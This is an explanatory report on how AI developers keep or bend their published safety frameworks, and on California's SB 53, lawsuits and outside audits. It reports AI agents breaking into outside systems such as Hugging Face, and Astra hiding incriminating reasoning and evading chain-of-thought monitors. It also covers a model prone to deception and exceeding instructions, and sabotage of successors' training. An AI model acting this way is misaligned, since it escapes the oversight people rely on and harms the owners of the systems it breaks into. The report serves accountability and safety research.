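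Anthropic also discovered that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already dropped its commitment to pause by then, and it did not announce a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Only OpenAI, which had a halt rule, held back training. That is what one would expect if such rules work, but the comparison covers only two companies, their incidents differed, and part of OpenAI's pause apparently began before its rule applied.

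### The missing standard

OpenAI does not appear to have published a standard for "critical" safeguards like the one it published for "high" models, but it has published a good deal about what it did. The August posts describe stronger isolation for risky work and how quickly staff must respond to alarms. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI says it cannot release in full because the details could help attackers.

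These documents describe the safeguards but not how effective they had to be. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Without a pass mark fixed beforehand, readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough, or accepted because it was what the model achieved.

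OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole were still sufficient, partly because Astra was otherwise better behaved. That may be right, but a published standard would have stated in advance how much weaker the monitoring could get before OpenAI had to delay the release.

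OpenAI was still writing its rules weeks after the release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, set out "initial guidelines" for the evidence the company should have before continuing a large training run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. It may well have had a complete internal standard for Astra by August 28, but outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI met the one condition that entitled it to resume.

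### How people judged the Astra decision

OpenAI presented its slowdown as keeping a promise. The news site DIGIT quoted it as having "always said we would take action" if its models' abilities called for it. Sceptics mostly objected that the slowdown was too limited. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies" because it covered one kind of training and let smaller runs continue. Axios similarly wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work but "neither is stopping".

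OpenAI's two-week interruption was short compared with the pauses of months or years that people had in mind when they argued about halt rules. But a halt is supposed to end when the safeguards are ready, and a company that gets them ready quickly has not broken the rule. The stronger objection is to how OpenAI decided they were ready, because the same leaders who wanted to release the model judged the evidence.

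OpenAI gave up more in late September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on tests of its behaviour. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI with taking its duty seriously, but objected that a private company should not be deciding alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

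It is unclear how much the framework contributed to that cancellation. It had no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions, but it did require protection against misaligned behaviour in models with "critical" abilities, so the poor results may have meant that GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards were inadequate under that rule. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which could refer to the framework's standard or a separate one. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that a rule written in 2025 made it do so.

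### When a company replaces its tests

No one can apply a threshold written in words, such as "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat", without tests and numerical cutoffs. The company chooses both and can change them without amending the framework.

In assessing Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI retired two tests it had been using provisionally for the "critical" level and introduced three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. It wrote that choosing a pass mark for the new tests was difficult, and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

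OpenAI published Astra's scores on the retired tests as well as the new ones. Without the old scores, readers might have suspected that it had switched to tests Astra would fail. On one retired test, in which a model had to pick out the protein that would bind to a target, Astra scored zero against a level of concern of 30%. On the other, which involved designing DNA sequences, it beat a standard tool 11% of the time against a level of concern of 90%. It also stayed below the level of concern on all three new tests, so the change of tests did not affect the verdict. OpenAI explained its reasons for the change, which included a flaw that let some versions of the model guess how many proteins in each question were correct. This is close to the CONSORT standard for researchers who change an outcome, and most of the trial teams in the COMPare project did worse.

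### Disputes over the wording

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a company released a model and then argued that a rule did not apply to it. The Midas Project complained about all three. The companies' replies below come from Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, so they may not give the companies' full arguments.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model whose cyberattack capability it treated as "high". For such models, the table of safeguards in OpenAI's framework lists protection against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction.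 It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded the wording was not ambiguous.

The text gives OpenAI's reading only a little support. The table's risk column lists long-range autonomy as something that would make a model with strong hacking skills more dangerous, but the column of required safeguards doesn't include it as a condition. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only to models with an ability that the company can't measure, so OpenAI could never establish that the requirement applies. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason not to add safeguards, although Anthropic had added them in 2025 because of a similar uncertainty.

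Even so, OpenAI itself disclosed the problem and explained its reasoning, so readers of its report could at least dispute that reasoning. Trial researchers who departed from their plans usually did not disclose that they had.

In its framework, Google promises new safety tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new safety tests, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model covered it. Google later said that it had also run further tests and that these confirmed the release was safe.

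A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would contradict Google's first answer. A score 2.7 times as high on a reasoning test is a material increase by any ordinary standard, though the test does not measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If Google ran the extra tests before the release, it kept its promise to test, but because it at first pointed to the older model's results, the public had no new ones to examine.

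xAI's August 2025 framework included an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

That defence would be reasonable if xAI had written the exception into the framework. xAI had published the framework only a week earlier, when it presumably knew what it was about to release. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, which often acts on a computer with little supervision, than in one used only for chat. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. From that single result, it is unclear whether the threshold led xAI to make the model more honest or the company adjusted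 the model or the test until it passed.

Karnofsky doubts thresholds largely because they are hard to interpret. The Grok case suggests that a clear threshold is not enough, because the company may still be free to decide which models it covers. Nobody disputed the number, but xAI disputed which models it applied to.

### Conduct, visibility and punishment

Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra are the best evidence that published thresholds change what developers do. Each company spent heavily on specific protections soon after finding that it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and gave the threshold as its reason. Either company might have built some of these protections anyway, since a competitor's accident or an angry customer can also make a company cautious, as the Hugging Face incident did. But both companies added the protections at the point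 their frameworks had specified, and applied them to the models that had reached it.

In both cases the company could meet the requirement and still release the model. No developer is known to have withheld a finished model for long because of a threshold it had already published, except possibly in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. The record therefore supports Karnofsky's claim that frameworks help companies get safeguards built, but it does not show whether a company would follow its framework if the safeguards could not be ready for a year.

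Departures were easiest to see when the company had committed to a number on a public test. Anyone could compare xAI's 71.9% result with its 50% limit. For GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders had to read two documents closely and needed an admission from OpenAI. They could not tell whether there had been a departure with Deep Think, because they lacked Google's test results, or with the restart of Astra's training, because they lacked the standard. The COMPare team had the same kind of problem with trials whose protocols were confidential.

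Critics published their objections in all three disputes, but the companies went unpunished and the models stayed on sale. A journal editor can refuse a paper until its authors explain a switched outcome, but, as Gallagher points out, no independent body could rule on what OpenAI's wording meant before the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. Each company interpreted its own rule in a way that allowed the release.

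## Laws that require AI developers to follow their own protocols

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but does not appear to have collected any fines yet. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to satisfy the law and kept their better-known frameworks as voluntary policies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over models that had escaped its control, but brought the case under much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

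### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

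Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, the safeguards it applies after testing a model, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using models inside the company. But SB 53 sets no thresholds and requires no particular safeguards. If a company wrote a framework that never calls for a delay, the law would require very little of it.

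When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to comply. It can do this in a system card. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. The ban covers blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the framework itself. It doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promises a safeguard and later changes its mind probably hasn't violated the ban.

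A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to explain publicly why it made outside checks optional that month, a change it left out of its change log.

The rule is weaker than the one for clinical trials in two ways. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions of their protocols online, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov automatically preserves old versions of trial records. Companies also have 30 days after changing a protocol to publish the change, so a company might release a model under a looser rule before the public has seen that rule. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from loosening a threshold after testing a model that would have crossed it.

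Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which depends on how serious the violation was. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, such as whether a company that leaves the same assessment out of three system cards has broken the law once or three times. It also doesn't assign any agency to inspect companies. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators amended it to remove that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

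The attorney general therefore depends heavily on people inside the companies. SB 53 protects employees who work on managing serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities. An employee who sues over a punishment must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Employees with other jobs don't get this protection, even if they learn of a violation.

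### Legal frameworks beside voluntary ones

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the document California requires.

If a company can be fined for breaking its safety protocol, it has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI's two documents provide some evidence of this, although the one required by law covers more risks.

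| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Dropped in 2025 | Listed as a risk, but with no tiers |
| Highest level for cyberattacks | "Critical" | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
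| Safeguards for each level | A table for "high" models | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Response to the highest level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No halt rule, but no release while the risk is unacceptable |

OpenAI's most demanding commitments are in the voluntary document. The legal framework has no equivalent of the halt rule that applied to Astra, and it lets OpenAI decide what level of risk is acceptable and which safeguards are appropriate. OpenAI says it has fixed in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework doesn't list them. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it doesn't promise to do so again.

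But SB 53 and the EU's rules also seem to have led OpenAI to cover more. The newer document's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match those in SB 53, and it includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Because OpenAI wrote the two documents for different purposes, comparing them can't show that fear of fines made it weaken its promises. The company also hadn't been steadily strengthening its voluntary rules before the law came in.

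The division matters most when a company wants to change a rule. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could delete the halt rule without publishing a justification. Similarly, Anthropic's commitment to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so removing it in February 2026 probably did not change the company's legal duties.

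The attorney general could argue that the voluntary documents count too. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. If a court accepted this argument, companies could not avoid liability by moving their strictest promises into a second document, but they might decide it was safer not to publish one.

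### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, the group said that OpenAI's legal framework describes risk tiers, but that OpenAI had not published them for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law lets companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

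OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit the regulations.

The allegation is weakest for manipulation, because OpenAI has not defined any tiers for it. For cyberattacks, OpenAI published a rating of "critical" for Astra, a rating with almost the same definition as Tier 3. Readers can work out the tier by comparing the two frameworks, although OpenAI could have stated it in one sentence.

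Omitting the loss-of-control tier is more serious. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, so a rating under that framework can't stand in for the missing tier. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 requires the company to summarize such an assessment and include its result when it releases a model. OpenAI published tests of Astra's behavior but didn't say which loss-of-control tier they implied.

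OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its framework, which commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". A court might accept that these phrases left OpenAI free to omit a tier. The framework would then be difficult to violate, because OpenAI could decide for each model whether assigning a tier was appropriate.

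The attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have acted on this allegation. In February, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Bonta is not known to have brought a case over that model either.

### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

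- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to draw out that behaviour.

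When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident didn't meet this reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No one is known to have been hurt, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. That leaves deception as the only plausible ground for requiring a report. A model can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, so the state's reading is reasonable. But under that reading, a developer doesn't have to tell the state when its model attacks another company's systems, provided the damage is small enough.

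This gap concerns only the duty to report. OpenAI still had to follow its framework, in which it says it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections by default. The attorney general could ask whether it did so in July. OpenAI might answer that it had promised to isolate its models but had not promised that the isolation would always hold.

In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

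Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's approach but want California to make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents.

### Suing over misleading safety claims

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. In late September, it subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

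California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. He also accuses the company of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and says that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

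OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It said it took the problem seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on these allegations and denials.

The Unfair Competition Law can cover conduct that SB 53 does not. Bonta can argue that OpenAI's public statements were likely to deceive people, without having to show that anyone died or that OpenAI broke a rule in its framework. Ordinarily, he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone either. He can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework.

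The Unfair Competition Law also allows people other than the attorney general to sue. In November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists attempts to get into a university's digital library, an Australian health database and a paid store of vote counts in Georgia. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property.

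States without a law like SB 53 can also sue developers under consumer-protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The state is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer-protection law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and also accuses the company of negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation.

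Securities law may also give developers a reason to follow their protocols. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so investors who lose money could sue if the company misled them about something important, possibly including whether it follows its safety policies. Courts often treat general claims, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as too vague to mislead an investor. A specific promise to add a safeguard at a stated threshold would give investors a better case.

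Consumer-protection and securities law thus share a weakness with SB 53. They punish a company for untrue or misleading statements, so it can lower its risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Public nuisance law instead concerns the danger itself, so Bonta can use it to argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, whatever the company had promised.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

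New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Her office said at the time that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and that repeat violations could cost up to $3 million each.

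The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the longer document it keeps for the code. Under the code, the European Commission's AI Office can see the full version.

OpenAI's European commitments also continue after it releases a model. If it has reasonable grounds to think its justification for accepting a model's risks is no longer valid, for instance after a serious incident, it must reassess the risks and update its report to regulators as appropriate. At least every six months, it must consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models. If it finds it has not followed the code, it has promised to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. California requires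 a public report at release but has no similar rule about updating it.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the companies' agents broke into other systems. If they are right, the Commission could have strong powers over the models companies sell but much weaker ones over those tests.

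### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one, according to Barmann. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. SB 53 states that it does not apply where it is pre-empted or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

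To avoid duplicate incident reporting, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A company that chose this option would still break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. SB 53 has no similar provision for the duty to follow a published framework. If Congress overrode that duty without replacing it, Anthropic and OpenAI could go back to treating all their frameworks as voluntary, at least in California.

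## Outside review of whether AI developers keep their commitments

In October 2026 the testing group METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the company's own report fell far short of proving this. Anthropic's policy did not require it to act on this finding.

How much a reviewer can achieve depends on what the company lets it see, who chooses and pays it, whether it may publish, and whether a bad finding has consequences. Outside reviewers with access to a company's internal information can discover things that never become public, but the company must grant that access. Critics who work from public documents don't need permission, but they can check only what the company has chosen to disclose.

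### METR's October review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument concerned sabotage by models that Anthropic's own staff rely on heavily. Such a model might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

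The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this kind of assurance weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

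Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. The examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### More access and more redactions

Anthropic had changed the terms by the time that review appeared. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings but can no longer veto its conclusions.

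METR published two high-access studies on November 5, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could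 and could not discuss.

One disclosed detail shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report's central estimate was just below two. The private report described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

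The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's AI research threshold depends partly on whether AI has caused such a doubling. A reviewer with the private report could see how narrow the margin was.

### When Anthropic must have a review

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its AI research threshold and the company has redacted so much that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, though that review may stay private.

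Anthropic had not declared any model past the threshold when METR reviewed the August report, so those reviews were apparently voluntary or at the Trust's request. METR's view that a model may have crossed an early warning threshold doesn't make a review compulsory, because the company has to reach that conclusion itself.

For a compulsory review, Anthropic picks reviewers who have experience of testing dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of those people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewers.

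The reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish, within 30 days, their views on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were fair. They have to protect confidential details but may otherwise criticise the company freely.

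These terms are good for learning what a reviewer thinks, but they give the reviewer no power over the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They may decide before the reviewers have seen it, because Anthropic can send reviewers the report up to a week after it goes to the board. With 30 more days for comments, the public review could appear 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board's own review. If the reviewers disagree with the assessment, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model or reply to them.

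The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The checker could find that a Risk Report was late, but wouldn't judge whether the report was right about the danger. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

### Scores based on public documents

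The Midas Project relies mostly on what companies publish. It keeps Watchtower, a log of changes to their safety policies, which partly makes up for the lack of a registry that preserves old versions. It also compares companies' statements with their frameworks, as it did in its complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the public conduct of the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments from 2023 against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

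A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with good security could still score zero, because it has sensible reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. A score can also be too high if a company earns points for describing a practice that its staff don't follow.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the 2024 Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and no clear capability level at which they would pause.

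This score measures how much a company has promised. A developer with a detailed framework that it ignores would outscore one with a vague framework and careful staff. Neither kind of score would reveal an unmonitored training run unless the company disclosed it.

| Check | What the reviewer sees | Who chooses the reviewer | Publication | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review | One internal report | Anthropic | In full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it | Nothing required |
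| METR's November 2026 studies | Internal report and extensive other data | Anthropic | Main conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Nothing required |
| Compulsory review under Anthropic's policy | Report with only legal redactions | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Public comments within 30 days | Nothing required |
| Anthropic's annual procedural check | Not specified | Anthropic | Not promised | Not specified |
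| Policy trackers and scorecards | Public documents | The critics themselves | In full | Bad publicity, and sometimes a complaint to a regulator |

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

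The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. That may help if the auditors point out which requirements nobody could check, but the companies can't yet choose an auditor for its ability to test the controls the standards require. Anthropic says the pledge covers "auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from an accounting firm confirming that a committee met to a specialist trying to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

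The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a way to classify such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as using secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks of the whole company, designed to work even if it tries to deceive the auditors. The first level is meant as a starting point for frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

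A stated level of assurance would help readers interpret a favourable verdict. METR's October review would rank near the bottom of any such scale because it relied on a single internal document, a limit METR stated clearly. A less scrupulous auditor could give the same verdict on the same evidence and let readers assume it had reviewed everything.

### Auditing a weak rule

Gallagher's objection that an auditor can only confirm compliance with a vague framework applies fully to Anthropic's annual procedural check. If the policy permits a release, a procedural auditor has no grounds to object. Critics also think the rules have become weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop and that its legal compliance framework has no binding provisions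 on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

METR's reviewers avoided this problem by asking whether the risk was low and whether Anthropic's argument supported that conclusion. They could therefore fault the report without finding any breach of the policy. An auditor of a company with a very weak framework could do the same if its terms of engagement allowed it to assess the danger as well as compliance with the framework.

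When reviewers judge the danger without a pass mark, however, they can say that a company's argument is poor, but the company can reply that it never promised a better one. Checking whether a company did what it said is separate from checking whether that was enough, and the policy's annual check covers only part of the first. The terms set for the White House accord's auditors will matter for the same reason.

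### Reviewers who need the company's permission

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

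The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access by choice, whereas a bank can't deny its regulators access after a bad report. The policy bars reviewers who are relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff, which partly addresses the complaint about closeness, but it doesn't bar friends, former colleagues or people who hope to work at the company.

METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once and suggested that the company may have passed a warning threshold it had not declared, so its published findings don't look like those of a captured reviewer. But outsiders can't see what a reviewer left out to keep its access, and they can't check conclusions whose evidence the company has removed. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If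 a second team could repeat a test, readers wouldn't have to trust the first team as much.

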